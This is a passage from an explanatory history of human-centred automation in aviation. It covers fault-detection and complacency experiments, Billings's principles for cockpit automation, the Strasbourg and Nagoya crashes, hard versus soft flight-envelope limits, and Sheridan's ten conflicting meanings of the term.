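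The design of the autopilot may explain this pattern. The autopilot did not adapt to the jump, so anyone watching could see the cursor begin to swing. Suppose a controller with a gain of 1 and no delay steers the same way before and after the jump. Beforehand, an error almost vanishes within one swing of the cursor, but afterwards each swing is about 72 percent as large as the last. A person in control feels the change early but can also adapt to it, and good adaptation removes the visible evidence. Wickens and Kessel mention earlier reports of people who adapted successfully without noticing that anything had changed.

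They attributed the faster detection to information from the hand and arm, but a later test cast doubt on this. Gawron reports that they had expected people to be worse at detecting failures with a stick that offered no resistance than with one that did, but people were not.

The five subjects had practised both jobs, so their experience of controlling might have helped them when they watched. In a 1978 follow-up, *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens therefore trained separate groups, with 16 or 18 students in all (the paper gives both figures). This time, the students who controlled the cursor were both faster and more accurate than those who watched.

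After three days, some of the students switched between controlling and watching. Those who moved from controlling to watching did better than students who were new to watching. Students who continued watching gained nothing from their first three days, and those who moved from watching to controlling gained little, and only briefly. This part of the experiment bears on skill and supports Bainbridge's concern about operators who have never controlled the process by hand. But it covered only six days, so it cannot show how long the benefit of manual experience lasts.

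In a 1976 passage that Gawron quotes, Sheridan had already suggested that people should control if their own control movements help them to adapt quickly, and should monitor if steering would take attention away from other displays that might reveal a fault. William Rouse came to much the same conclusion in 1981. In *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (1981), Ephrath and Young asked whether the human should be an active element in the loop or a supervisor. Bainbridge reports that they found overall control was better by hand with a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

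Workload is probably not the whole explanation. Ephrath and Curry concluded that the pilot's role mattered even apart from workload, and the experiments also used different faults. Young, and Wickens and Kessel, changed how the system responded to its controls, whereas Ephrath disturbed the flight path. Like the driver with the soft tyre, a pilot might correct such a disturbance without recognising it as a fault. Keeping a person in the control loop can therefore make some faults easier to detect and others harder.

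Automation also changes which other tasks interfere with detecting failures. In another experiment that Gawron describes, Wickens and Kessel found that mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures when they were watching a system, while a second tracking task made them worse when they were controlling it. An autopilot frees the pilot's hands, but other mental work can still take attention away from monitoring it.

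### Complacency

Research on complacency also concerned fault detection, but focused on how past experience of a machine affects the people who monitor it. Complacency means insufficient checking of automation that has usually worked. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The subjects steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to detect any that it missed.

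For some subjects, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, subjects with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance.

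When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. Boredom or a general inability to keep watching is therefore unlikely to explain the failures people missed when they had several tasks, at least in sessions of half an hour. More likely, they gave less attention to the task that the automation seemed to be handling well. This is often sensible, because a pilot who constantly checked every automatic device would save no effort by having it and would neglect other tasks.

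Bainbridge's vigilance problem and this form of complacency call for different remedies. A person who has watched a quiet screen for an hour may need something to do, while one already steering and managing fuel may need less. Gawron also describes a later experiment from the same line of research in which people monitored the engine by hand or left this to an automatic routine, again alongside other tasks. They detected 70 percent of malfunctions when they monitored the engine themselves and less than 40 percent when they watched the routine.

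### Taking over

Noticing a fault is only the first step in recovering from it. In a 1996 simulator experiment by Dennis Beringer, summarised by Gawron, 29 pilots responded to autopilot malfunctions. They took between 12 and 54 seconds to respond when the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees a second, and between 21 and 85 seconds when it changed the pitch at 0.2 degrees a second. At that rate, the nose would move 17 degrees in 85 seconds. Sheridan warns that switching off the automation isn't an easy solution either, because people may need much longer than designers expect to work out what has gone wrong and regain control.

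Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this stage of recovery in 1995, focusing on situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In their experiment, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a computer program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules. After the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions.

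This experiment tested awareness and takeover together, but in the decision loop rather than the control loop. Nobody had to regain a feel for a stick or stop a process from oscillating, so the delay cannot have come from faded manual skill. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while using the expert system. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from the shift from active to passive processing of information.

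Their explanation goes beyond the problem at Three Mile Island, where operators had misleading instruments that engineers could replace. If people understand less because they only receive decisions a computer has already made, even a complete and accurate display may not keep them ready to take over. They may need to keep making some of the decisions themselves. However, an association between low awareness and slow decisions does not prove that one causes the other. Billings was developing much the same idea into design principles for airliners.

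## 1989–1997: Billings's case for human-centred aircraft automation

In 1989, the Air Transport Association, the trade body for US airlines, published a national plan for reducing human error in aviation and listed automation as its first concern. During the 1970s and early 1980s, the industry had believed in automating as much as possible, expecting lighter workloads and safer flights. The association agreed that automation had brought many of these benefits, but accidents and incidents had made it doubt the policy. It complained above all that aviation lacked a "scientifically based philosophy of automation" for dividing tasks between machines and pilots.

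In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) set out to supply one, drawing on 35 years of work with pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers. He did not invent the phrase. NASA had already made human-centred automation a research goal by October 1989, according to the record of its *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference* that month. Sheridan and staff from Boeing, Douglas and the pilots' union reviewed a draft of Billings's report.

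Billings did not claim that automation had made flying more dangerous. Highly automated airliners with two pilots had been in service for ten years, and over that time US accident rates had stayed level or fallen. But forecasters expected passenger numbers to grow by 75 percent by the end of the century, so a steady rate would mean more crashes. He also thought that some recent accidents belonged to a new and preventable class:

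- At Detroit and Dallas, crews tried to take off with the wing flaps wrongly set, and the alarm that should have warned them stayed silent.
- Over the Pacific near San Francisco, the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 compensated for a failed engine until it could do no more. The crew did not notice, although several instruments showed it.
- After leaving Frankfurt, the crew of an Aeromexico DC-10 misunderstood which mode the automation was in, and the aircraft stalled at high altitude.
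- At Bangalore, an Indian Airlines A320 hit the ground short of the runway after its crew apparently realised too late that they needed to change the descent mode.

Each of these accidents had other causes too. Billings chose them to illustrate a problem, so they cannot show how often automation causes accidents or how many it prevents.

### A tool that cooperates

Billings defines human-centred automation as "automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". He regards automation as a tool, though one that may be able to learn and to carry out a task unaided. *Operator modeling in commercial aviation*, the summary of a Georgia Tech project in the same NASA programme, defines human-centred automation more narrowly, as automation that helps the crew "rather than replacing them". An autopilot is hard to place under this narrower definition,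 since it takes over manual control from the pilot. Billings can include it because the pilot still directs it.

Billings's definition of human-centred automation excludes a fully autonomous aircraft, because people have no critical role in it after designing it. A remotely controlled aircraft can still qualify, since its pilot works from elsewhere. This distinction is only about what the term means. Proof that pilotless airliners were safer would not change the definition, but it would give airlines less reason to want human-centred automation.

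The definition also doesn't establish who should prevail when pilot and machine disagree, because two parties can cooperate as equals. Billings therefore needs a separate argument for putting the pilot in charge.

### From responsibility to command

His argument runs as follows:

1. The pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight.
2. The pilot must therefore be in command.
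3. To command effectively, the pilot must take an active part in the operation.
4. To take an active part, the pilot must have information about it.
5. Because automation can fail, the pilot must be able to monitor it.
6. To be open to monitoring, automation must behave predictably.
7. Because people also fail, automation must be able to monitor the pilot.
8. Pilots, controllers and automated systems must know one another's intentions, because nobody can recognise an error without knowing the goal.

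Billings calls the pilot's command axiomatic in civil aviation and presents the rest of his case as following from it. US regulations do tie responsibility to command, since they give the pilot almost unlimited authority to keep the flight safe. But regulators could change the rules to make the manufacturer responsible for whatever its computers decide, and the pilot would then need less authority.

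It is unfair to hold people responsible for what they have no power to prevent, which is a good reason not to blame a pilot whom a computer has overruled. But a lawmaker could satisfy this principle either by giving the pilot more power or by taking away some of the responsibility. Choosing more power requires the further premise that flights are safer when the pilot has it.

Billings supports this premise with human strengths much like those on the Fitts list, above all the ability to cope with the unexpected, such as unpredictable weather and aircraft failures nobody planned for. In one of his examples, an engine failure in 1989 left a United Airlines DC-10 without any hydraulic power. The crew reached Sioux City by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than half of the people on board survived.

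Such cases are a strong reason to have someone aboard who can improvise, but a weaker reason to let that person overrule a working computer at any time. Billings reports that human error contributes to about two-thirds of airline accidents, although this figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented. He says designers must show conclusively that automation will neither fail nor prove inadequate before aviation considers another view. No designer could prove that automation meets this standard, which no pilot could meet either.

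### Three kinds of automation

Billings adapts a classification of aircraft automation by Delmar Fadden of Boeing. Control automation flies the aircraft and runs its subsystems, such as fuel and electrical power. Information automation shows the crew the aircraft's position and state. Billings adds management automation, which directs the other two to achieve the pilot's goals for the flight. The main example is the flight management system, a computer into which pilots enter the route.

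Together they support nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft at the right pitch and bank, a middle loop holds its heading, altitude and speed, and the outermost follows the route. An autopilot that takes over the inner loop lowers the bandwidth of the pilot's task, much as the computer beside the arm on the Moon did for the operator on Earth. The flight management system lowers it further.

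Each addition, however, gives the pilot another machine to understand and watch. Billings called this a paradox because automation reduced the pilot's physical work while increasing the mental work. Field studies had suggested that automation reduced workload mostly in cruise, when it was already low, and could add to it during climb and descent, when it was high. After a late change of runway, for instance, a pilot might have to type new instructions into a computer just when the aircraft needed attention. Billings did not know whether this added workload was inherent in automation or the result of awkward controls.

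### How much the pilot takes part

Billings arranges the pilot's possible roles on a scale from direct control to almost no involvement.

| Arrangement | What the pilot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manual control | Flies without even the usual stability aids | Flying with the yaw dampers, which suppress side-to-side swinging, switched off |
| Assisted manual control | Steers with help | Following a display that shows which way to steer |
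| Shared control | Steers through a computer that reshapes and limits the commands | The A320's basic control system |
| Management by delegation | Gives the autopilot specific targets | Setting a heading or altitude |
| Management by consent | Sets goals and approves each new phase | The A320 waits for the pilot's action before starting a programmed descent from cruise |
| Management by exception | Sets goals and intervenes to change something | A flight management system follows a programmed route |
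| Autonomous operation | Nothing, in normal conditions | The MD-11's computers rearrange its subsystems after a fault |

Management by consent resembles level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts if the human approves. Management by exception is closer to level 6. But Billings described work over a whole flight, not a single elementary decision, and he expected pilots to combine arrangements. For example, a pilot might set the thrust by hand while an autopilot steers.

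This scale complicates the claim that a commander must take an active part. A ship's captain can command without touching the wheel, and Billings accepts that a pilot may take part by managing people or machines. A pilot who programmed the computer before take-off and has only watched it since is still managing it, and so technically meets the requirement. But Billings thought crews such as the one on the China Airlines 747 had become too remote from what the aircraft was doing, and that designers should give pilots relevant work throughout the flight.

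Billings knew that this would be difficult. Pilots resent tasks that exist only to check that they are awake, and find ways around them. One airline suggested that long-haul crews could do useful work instead by revising the flight plan to save fuel. Billings also favoured management by consent, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to stop pilots from approving actions without thinking about them. Endsley and Kiris later found in an experiment that people who kept more control over decisions lost less situation awareness, which gave Billings some support.

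### Seeing what the machine is doing

A pilot can have information available and still not be informed. The instruments on the China Airlines 747 showed that the autopilot was at its limit, and those on the aircraft at Bangalore showed the airspeed falling. Billings warns that too much information can be as dangerous as too little, and that pilots will ask for all they can get.

The A320 also raised the question of how pilots should receive information. On older airliners, the two pilots' control columns were connected and the autopilot moved them too, so each pilot could see and feel what the other pilot or the autopilot was doing. The A320's sidesticks move independently, and its thrust levers stay still when the computer changes the thrust, so pilots have to read these changes from displays. Many people in aviation objected, but Billings knew of no problems caused by the lack of feedback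 between the sidesticks. He concluded that there might be several good ways to inform a pilot.

Monitoring also requires information that is independent of the machine being monitored. Billings imagines a computer that steers an airliner along the taxiways in fog so thick that the pilot can see nothing outside. The pilot could not tell whether the computer was on course. An independent sensor, such as a radar that produced an image of the taxiway, could give the pilot a way to check the computer's course.

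Having a computer monitor the pilot creates tension with the pilot's command, because the pilot is no longer in charge if the computer blocks an action instead of only questioning it. Billings mostly prefers questions and warnings, but his guidelines also allow automation to prevent pilots from selecting an unsafe autopilot mode and to prohibit some hazardous instructions. He therefore accepts some limits on the pilot's authority, but his principles alone do not determine which limits.

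### Ten attributes

Billings also lists ten qualities that designers should seek. Most of his examples come from existing aircraft, and several are failures.

| Attribute | What it requires | Billings's example |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable | Automation can explain its actions | A collision-avoidance system shows nearby traffic before it calls for a manoeuvre |
| Subordinate | It takes command only in situations defined beforehand | A bad case: engine controllers that cut an overspeeding engine to idle, whether or not the other engines are running |
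| Predictable | It behaves as pilots expect from experience | A bad case: autopilots that climbed towards the chosen altitude so fast that pilots intervened, which switched off the function that would have levelled the aircraft |
| Adaptable | It suits changing circumstances | Aircraft suppress certain alerts during take-off |
| Comprehensible | Pilots can understand it | Pilots get a simple working model of a complex system that still holds when part of the system fails |
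| Flexible | It suits different pilots | A cassette loads a pilot's preferences before the flight |
| Dependable | It does what pilots tell it to do | A bad case: autopilots that sometimes turned away from the runway when they should have lined up with it |
| Informative | It keeps pilots informed | Displays hide non-essential information at critical moments |
| Error-resistant | It makes mistakes hard to commit | A computer asks for confirmation before carrying out a critical order |
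| Error-tolerant | It catches mistakes or limits the harm they do | A computer questions a western longitude entered between two eastern ones |

Following Fadden, Billings arranges most of the attributes in pairs that trade off against each other. Adaptable automation, for example, is harder to predict. In 1976, a wide-body jet landed with its autopilot in a mode that let the pilot steer through it. None of the crew had noticed that the autopilot was still on. The aircraft seemed to hang in the air just above the runway, and its tail struck the ground. Some airlines later disabled the mode on new aircraft, giving pilots fewer options in order to avoid confusion.

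Billings's attributes work better as a checklist than as a measure. He does not weight them, so designers cannot use them to determine whether a flexible cockpit is better than a simple one. He says only that compromises should favour keeping the pilot in the loop, and that designers must test the whole system with pilots of varying skill.

### Strasbourg and Nagoya

In two accidents over the next three years, the automation was set to do something the crew did not intend. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain ridge while approaching Strasbourg in the dark, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft should have been descending at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but it was losing about 3,300 feet a minute.

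Pilots set the angle and the rate of descent with the same knob. In one mode, the autopilot treated the number as an angle and the display showed "−3.3". In the other, it treated the number as a rate of descent in hundreds of feet a minute and the display showed "−33". French investigators could not establish exactly what had happened, but considered confusion between the two modes one of the most likely explanations.

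The difference was large. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet a minute horizontally. A slope of 3.3 degrees then requires a descent of

14,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet a minute

while 3,300 feet a minute gives a slope of about 13 degrees.

If the pilots did confuse the modes, the autopilot followed their instruction but had no information about their goal. A computer that compared the instruction with the published approach could have flagged the mismatch, just as Billings wanted one to flag an odd longitude. The pilots also did not act on the altimeters and vertical speed indicators, which showed the rapid descent, and the aircraft had no system to warn them of the approaching ground. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the rate of descent. This made the two modes harder to confuse, but the computer still had no information about what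 the pilots wanted.

At Nagoya on 26 April 1994, the crew and autopilot opposed each other more directly. The first officer of a China Airlines A300 was landing by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing and climb away. The captain noticed and told him to cancel it. The crew then switched on the autopilot with go-around mode still active, while the first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending.

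The column moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole tailplane from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit, to raise the nose. It corrected for the effect of the pilot's push without any information about the cause. For a time the two inputs partly cancelled out. The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the tailplane stayed where it was. When an automatic protection system increased the thrust and the captain decided to abandon the landing, the nose rose steeply. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

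The captain knew which mode the automation was in, so he had a good idea of what it was set to do, but he seems not to have understood how to stop it or what it had done to the tailplane. A hard push on the column disconnects the autopilot on many aircraft, but it did not on this one in go-around mode. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that changed this, but China Airlines had not yet installed it. The crew could have disconnected the autopilot with a button from the start, so they had the authority that Billings asked for but used it too late.

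After the Nagoya crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a team to study how crews worked with automation. Airbus, Boeing, Douglas, airlines and pilots' unions took part (FAA, 1996). According to FlightGlobal, the team's recommendations included clearer explanations of each manufacturer's automation philosophy and better guidance on when to disengage an autopilot. The team also wanted a review of all transport autopilots for conditions in which they could create a hazard, such as a subtle departure from the intended path.

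### From aircraft to aviation

In 1991, Billings had dealt with air traffic control only where it affected the cockpit. Billings (1996), in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, extended the principles to air traffic management and gave a more general diagnosis. He now connected the problems with four features of automation:

- Complexity makes a system hard to understand. As *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011), a blog article that summarises his list, puts it, the system may look simple because users get only a partial or metaphorical explanation.
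- Coupling means that a change in one part of the system alters another, sometimes in a part that the pilot is not watching.
- Autonomy means that the system can act without a fresh instruction.
- Opacity means that it gives people too little feedback about what it is doing.

At Nagoya, thrust and pitch were coupled, so one accidental command affected both. The autopilot then moved the tailplane without a new instruction, and the crew did not realise how far it had moved. Each of these features made the others more dangerous. A clear warning about the tailplane would have reduced the opacity and might have saved the aircraft on its own.

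The four features place less emphasis on the pilot's position in the chain of command and more on how people and machines exchange information. Billings now called for better communication, coordination and cooperation across the whole system, which in aviation includes controllers and airline staff as well as pilots. A change that one of them makes can surprise another. Woods and Sarter pursued the same theme in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998). An automation surprise happens when a machine does something its operators did not expect, often because they have lost track of its mode. Some airliners of the period had ten modes for changing altitude, several of which interacted with others.

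Billings expanded his reports into a book, *Aviation Automation*, in 1997, keeping the 1991 definition of human-centred automation word for word. The publisher's summary adds that complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity also cause trouble outside aviation, and Billings expected similar problems in air traffic control as it became more automated. There was less evidence for this wider claim. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), which applied human-centred automation to air traffic control, cautioned that most of the relevant research came from cockpits and the rest mainly from factories and process plants.

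### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Manufacturers still had to decide what an aircraft should do when its pilot asked for something dangerous. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, electrical signals and computers link the pilot's controls to the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely.

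Airbus gave the A320 hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the system is working normally. It limits the bank to 67 degrees, for example, and the load to 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. The two figures are closely related. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wings must support

1 / cos φ

times the weight, which reaches 2.5 at about 66 degrees. The computers also limit how steeply the wing meets the air, so that it does not stall.

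Airbus argued that hard limits help pilots in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift available, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Without such a limit, a frightened pilot might pull too gently and hit the mountain, or too hard and stall.

Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, which entered service in 1995. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the controls become harder to move, but a pilot who pushes or pulls harder can exceed it. Boeing held that the pilot should have final authority because designers cannot foresee every emergency. The resistance still warns the pilot that something is wrong and makes it harder to exceed a limit by accident.

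Billings had examined the same choice in 1991, when the 777 was still in design. He contrasted the A320 with the MD-11, whose pilots could override the limits by using more force. Fighter designers had split in a similar way. The American F-16 had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 let pilots exceed the limits as the handling gradually worsened. According to Mikoyan's chief test pilot, soft limits took more work to design but made better use of the pilot's judgement.

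Billings favoured soft limits. He thought hard limits gave the designer ultimate command while leaving the pilot responsible for the outcome. He cited a wide-body crew who had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. This example supports giving pilots ample room to manoeuvre, but it does not count against the A320's limit, which would have allowed the turn.

Billings's better evidence is a handful of flights in which pilots exceeded the legal load limits to recover from an upset. In nearly all of them, the aircraft survived with damage. Hard limits would have ruled out those recoveries, but they might also have prevented some of the upsets. The flights that survived are also no guide to how many other pilots would break an aircraft given the same freedom. Billings acknowledged that such emergencies were too rare to provide much evidence for either approach.

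The disagreement also shows that Billings's definition settles little by itself. Airbus could call its cockpit human-centred because it protected pilots from their own mistakes, and Boeing could say the same of its cockpit because it left pilots with final authority. By then Sheridan, who had commented on Billings's draft, was listing the different meanings people gave the phrase.

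## 1995–2014: Sheridan's ten meanings of human-centred automation

In the subtitle of *Human centered automation*, Sheridan (1995) asked whether the idea was an oxymoron or common sense. He wrote that it had become fashionable in many fields but that few people understood precisely what it meant. Those who used the phrase expected a person to monitor the automation, supervise subsystems that were presumably less intelligent, and step in when the automation failed. But by 1995 it was evident that people might do these jobs badly.

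Almost everyone favours human-centred automation in the common-sense meaning of the term, because hardly anyone would argue for ignoring the user. In 1997 the National Research Council described the usual alternative, a technology-centred approach in which designers respond to an accident by looking for a human error that contributed to it and automating the function where it occurred. They concentrate on the hardware and software and assume that the operator's job will become simpler. This often works, since automation cuts costs and eliminates some kinds of error, but it can also produce new errors because designers pay little attention to how people will use the device.

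The oxymoron comes from the definition of automation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines it as a device or system that does all or part of a job a person used to do. Human-centred automation would then take work away from people and put them at the centre of the work that remains. If the remaining work is watching for rare failures, the design relies on people for a task they do poorly and gives them less practice in the skills they need when a failure occurs.

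Sheridan eventually distinguished ten meanings of human-centred automation. Inagaki's *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation* (2006) credits them to Sheridan's book *Humans and Automation* (2002) and adds that Sheridan found contradictions among them. The Aerospace Corporation's workshop slides, *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), adapt the list from the book and set an objection beside each meaning. The table paraphrases the slides' version.

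| | What "human-centred automation" could mean | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give people the tasks that suit people and machines the tasks that suit machines | Nobody agrees on how best to do this |
| 2 | Make the operator a supervisor of automatic systems | Manual control may work best for many tasks |
| 3 | Keep the human operator in the decision and control loop | People can control only tasks with a bandwidth below one hertz, or one cycle a second |
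| 4 | Give the human final authority over the automation | This is not always the safest choice, and many systems have operators whom designers should not trust |
| 5 | Use friendly automation to make the job easier, more pleasant or more satisfying | This is fine as long as the system performs no worse |
| 6 | Give the operator as much power as possible, through automation or flexible controls | Operators may feel more powerful than they are |
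| 7 | Help the operator to trust the automation | Too much trust and too little both cause serious problems |
| 8 | Tell operators everything they should want to know | So much information will overwhelm them |
| 9 | Reduce human error and make people's responses more uniform | Variety is useful, and a good system tolerates some error |
| 10 | Find the best combination of human and automatic control, judged by explicit objectives | Designers often have no explicit objectives |

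Sheridan mostly objects to treating these aims as rules that hold everywhere, and he does not call any of them worthless. On matching tasks to people and machines, Inagaki quotes his reasoning that designers need data on how each performs in the particular context to use the Fitts list, and mostly lack it. Sheridan also borrowed Jordan's 1963 argument that designers should stop comparing people with machines but keep the facts about what each does well, because the two complement each other.

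McCandlish's experiment illustrates the objection about ease. His two subjects found the work much easier with automatic routines but did not finish it faster. An example from *Humans and Automation*, repeated in Andrew's (2003) review of the book, illustrates the false sense of power. An operator on the ground lost an expensive pilotless aircraft after mistaking one display mode for another. Extra modes give operators more options but leave them with less control if they lose track of which mode is on.

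### The one-hertz limit

Keeping a person in "the decision and control loop" is the meaning closest to what people usually mean by a human in the loop. Sheridan objects that people respond too slowly to control some processes. Adams's target, whose fastest component took 3.75 seconds a cycle (a bandwidth of about 0.27 hertz), was well within the limit of what a person can follow. A disturbance that pushed a car back and forth twice a second would be too fast.

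The limit roughly fits the simple model of the driver with a delayed picture. At the edge of stability, the car weaves with a period of four times the delay. If the delay is the driver's own reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the period is 1.2 seconds, which is a frequency of 0.83 hertz. A reaction time of 0.25 seconds would give one hertz. The limit applies to changes that a person has to notice before responding. People can keep up faster rhythms when they know when the next beat is due, as drummers do.

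The one-hertz upper limit is a reason to exclude people only from faster processes. An argument for excluding them from processes that change over hours needs different evidence. Three tasks of very different speeds show where each argument applies.

### Stabilising an unstable aircraft

If a gust lifts the nose of an ordinary airliner, the aircraft tends to return to its previous attitude. An unstable aircraft tends to pitch further and further away, and some fighters are unstable by design because this makes them more agile. The earlier equation needs one more term, in which *a* is the rate at which the error grows by itself:

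de/dt = a · e(t) − K · e(t − T)

Without correction, the error doubles every 0.693/*a* seconds. The gain *K* must be greater than *a*, or the error grows faster than the pilot removes it. The delay *T* also sets an upper limit on the gain. As the aircraft becomes more unstable, the two limits move closer together until they meet when *a × T* reaches 1, beyond which no gain keeps the aircraft stable. The table gives the stable range of gains, per second.

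| Time for the error to double | Person with a delay of 0.3 seconds | Computer with a delay of 0.01 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.69 to 4.8 | 0.69 to 157 |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.8 to 3.6 | 2.8 to 155 |
| 0.2 seconds | None | 3.5 to 155 |

With a doubling time of one second, the pilot has plenty of room for error. At a quarter of a second, the pilot must hold the gain within a narrow band for the whole flight, and at a fifth of a second, a pilot who controls in this way will lose the aircraft, however skilled. The exact figures mean little, because real pilots and aircraft are more complicated and a pilot can also respond to how fast the nose is moving, but any controller with a delay faces a limit of this kind.

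The engineer therefore has to give this loop to a computer. The pilot uses the stick to command a pitch or rate of turn, and the computer makes the many small corrections that hold it. The pilot is outside the fastest control loop but still decides where the aircraft goes and whether to turn back. Final authority over the stabilising computer would be of little use to the pilot, who could not keep the aircraft stable with it switched off.

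### Steering a route

An unforecast 20-knot crosswind pushes an airliner one nautical mile off its route in three minutes if nothing corrects for it. One correction every three minutes is about 0.006 hertz, far below Sheridan's limit. A person can easily make corrections at that rate, and so can an autopilot.

Pilots share control with the automation differently as a flight proceeds. In the usual pattern Inagaki describes, they control both the horizontal and the vertical path at take-off. During the climb they may keep the horizontal path and leave the vertical one to the automation, and in cruise they often hand over both. They may take one back for the descent.

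In one of Inagaki's examples, a crew is flying north with the computer set for an automatic landing on Runway 01, which points north. The controller tells them that they must instead use Runway 19, the same strip in the opposite direction, because of a very strong south wind. The change adds at least ten minutes and takes them over mountains. Runway 19 also lacks the equipment for an automatic landing, so they disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

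Before the call, the crew were outside the control loop but inside the decision loop, since they had chosen the computer's goals and could change them. Afterwards they were in both loops. The controller was never in the control loop, yet one instruction from the controller changed where the aircraft went. Keeping the pilots in the control loop throughout the flight would have given them hours of small corrections to make, but no more say over the route.

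Sheridan describes a similar arrangement for air traffic control as a whole. He sat on a National Research Council panel that debated how far to automate it. As Inagaki quotes him, the panel concluded that machines could and should do much of the work of gathering and analysing information, but that human controllers should make the decisions, apart from certain decision aids. Pilots then carry out the decisions and largely leave the flying to autopilots.

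### Watching a plant that drifts

A storage tank in a chemical plant is leaking, and its level falls by 1 percent of the tank's height every hour. The lowest safe level is 10 percent below normal, so the leak takes ten hours to become dangerous, longer than an eight-hour shift. An operator who reads the gauge every 15 minutes sees a drop of a quarter of a percent each time and may not think it means anything. If an automatic valve keeps topping up the tank, the gauge does not move at all.

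The operator has hours to act, so the difficulty lies in noticing the need to act rather than in reacting quickly. The 1998 National Research Council report lists unexpected, infrequent events first among the things controllers detect poorly, and describes these weaknesses as typical of skilled operators in other systems. Wiener and Parasuraman, who had both studied monitoring, were on the panel with Sheridan.

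People who only watch are roughly suited to tasks of intermediate bandwidth, slow enough to keep up with and fast enough to hold their attention. People who also act can stay attentive in slower loops. An operator who had to measure the loss every hour and set the inflow to match would have something to do in every cycle, and the supervisor of a robot arm on the Moon may act only every few minutes without losing interest. People become unreliable when long periods pass in which nothing calls for a response, and a low bandwidth makes such periods more likely but not inevitable.

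A computer can monitor the tank. If it has stored the earlier readings, it can display a fall of 4 percent four hours into the leak and estimate that six hours remain. The operators are outside the control loop until they choose to enter it, but they still decide whether to refill the tank, repair it or shut the plant down.

This arrangement depends on someone responding to the alarm. In September 2005, a 41,507-ton container ship struck and capsized a 19-ton fishing boat off Hokkaido. Inagaki cites a newspaper report that a collision alarm went off on the ship, but the navigator and the lookout did not take the necessary action.

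People can also be too slow for a decision loop. Inagaki compares collision warnings in airliners and cars. An airliner's collision-avoidance system calls for a manoeuvre 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and pilots are supposed to respond within five seconds. A car's warning leaves the driver a few seconds at most. Keeping a person in the decision loop and keeping them in the control loop are therefore separate demands. Designers can often leave decisions to a person when the task is too fast for that person to control, but in an emergency that lasts two seconds they may have to automate both.

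### Meanings that conflict

Several of the ten meanings contradict each other when applied to the same task. The clearest conflict is between making the operator a supervisor and keeping the operator in the control loop. Under Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, the computer closes that loop, so the supervisor is no longer in it.

Giving the operator final authority conflicts with reducing human error, because the operator can then overrule a machine that is right. The surest way to prevent this is to remove that authority. Inagaki cites a Japanese analysis of 359 head-on and rear-end collisions between 1993 and 2001. In 37.9 percent of them, the driver neither braked nor steered. Automatic braking might have helped these drivers, but it would have acted without their command. The analysis shows that when the decision is left to drivers, they sometimes fail to make one, but it covers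 only crashes, so it cannot show how often drivers fail to react to danger.

In the same year as Sheridan's paper, Inagaki used a probability analysis in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995) to argue that designers should not always insist on human control. He and Sheridan later argued in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012) that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context.

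Sheridan also objected to simply minimising error. The Aerospace Corporation's version of his objection credits Darwin with the idea of "requisite variety", a term to which the cybernetician Ross Ashby gave its exact meaning. A controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it may meet. If 12 kinds of fault each need a different response, a crew with only three responses can correct at most three of them. Some of the variation that designers count as error on a normal day is useful in an emergency. Training every crew to respond identically would make ordinary flights more predictable, but it might also remove the improvisation that saved lives at Sioux City.

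Trust conflicts with vigilance, and even the "right amount" of trust may leave no one watching for errors. Suppose checking one of a machine's decisions takes a minute and repairing the damage from a missed error takes four hours. If checks always find the error, they save time only when the machine errs more than once in 240 decisions. An operator who knows that it errs once in 1,000 has good reason to stop checking, although the errors will then go through. If an error could kill someone, checking every decision may be worthwhile, but 999 checks in 1,000 will find nothing, and few people can stay attentive under those conditions.

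Better information can ease this conflict. Inagaki explains that the older ground proximity warnings included false alarms that pilots had no effective way to check. Pilots ignored a correct warning in some crashes, and at other times relied too much on a system that could miss the terrain. A newer version colours the terrain on a display according to its height relative to the aircraft, so pilots can see the reason for a warning and may even anticipate it. In the example above, a display that cut the check from a minute to a second would make checking worthwhile even for a machine that erred once in 14,000 decisions. That works only if the display stays simple, because telling operators everything would make each check slower again.

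### The best combination

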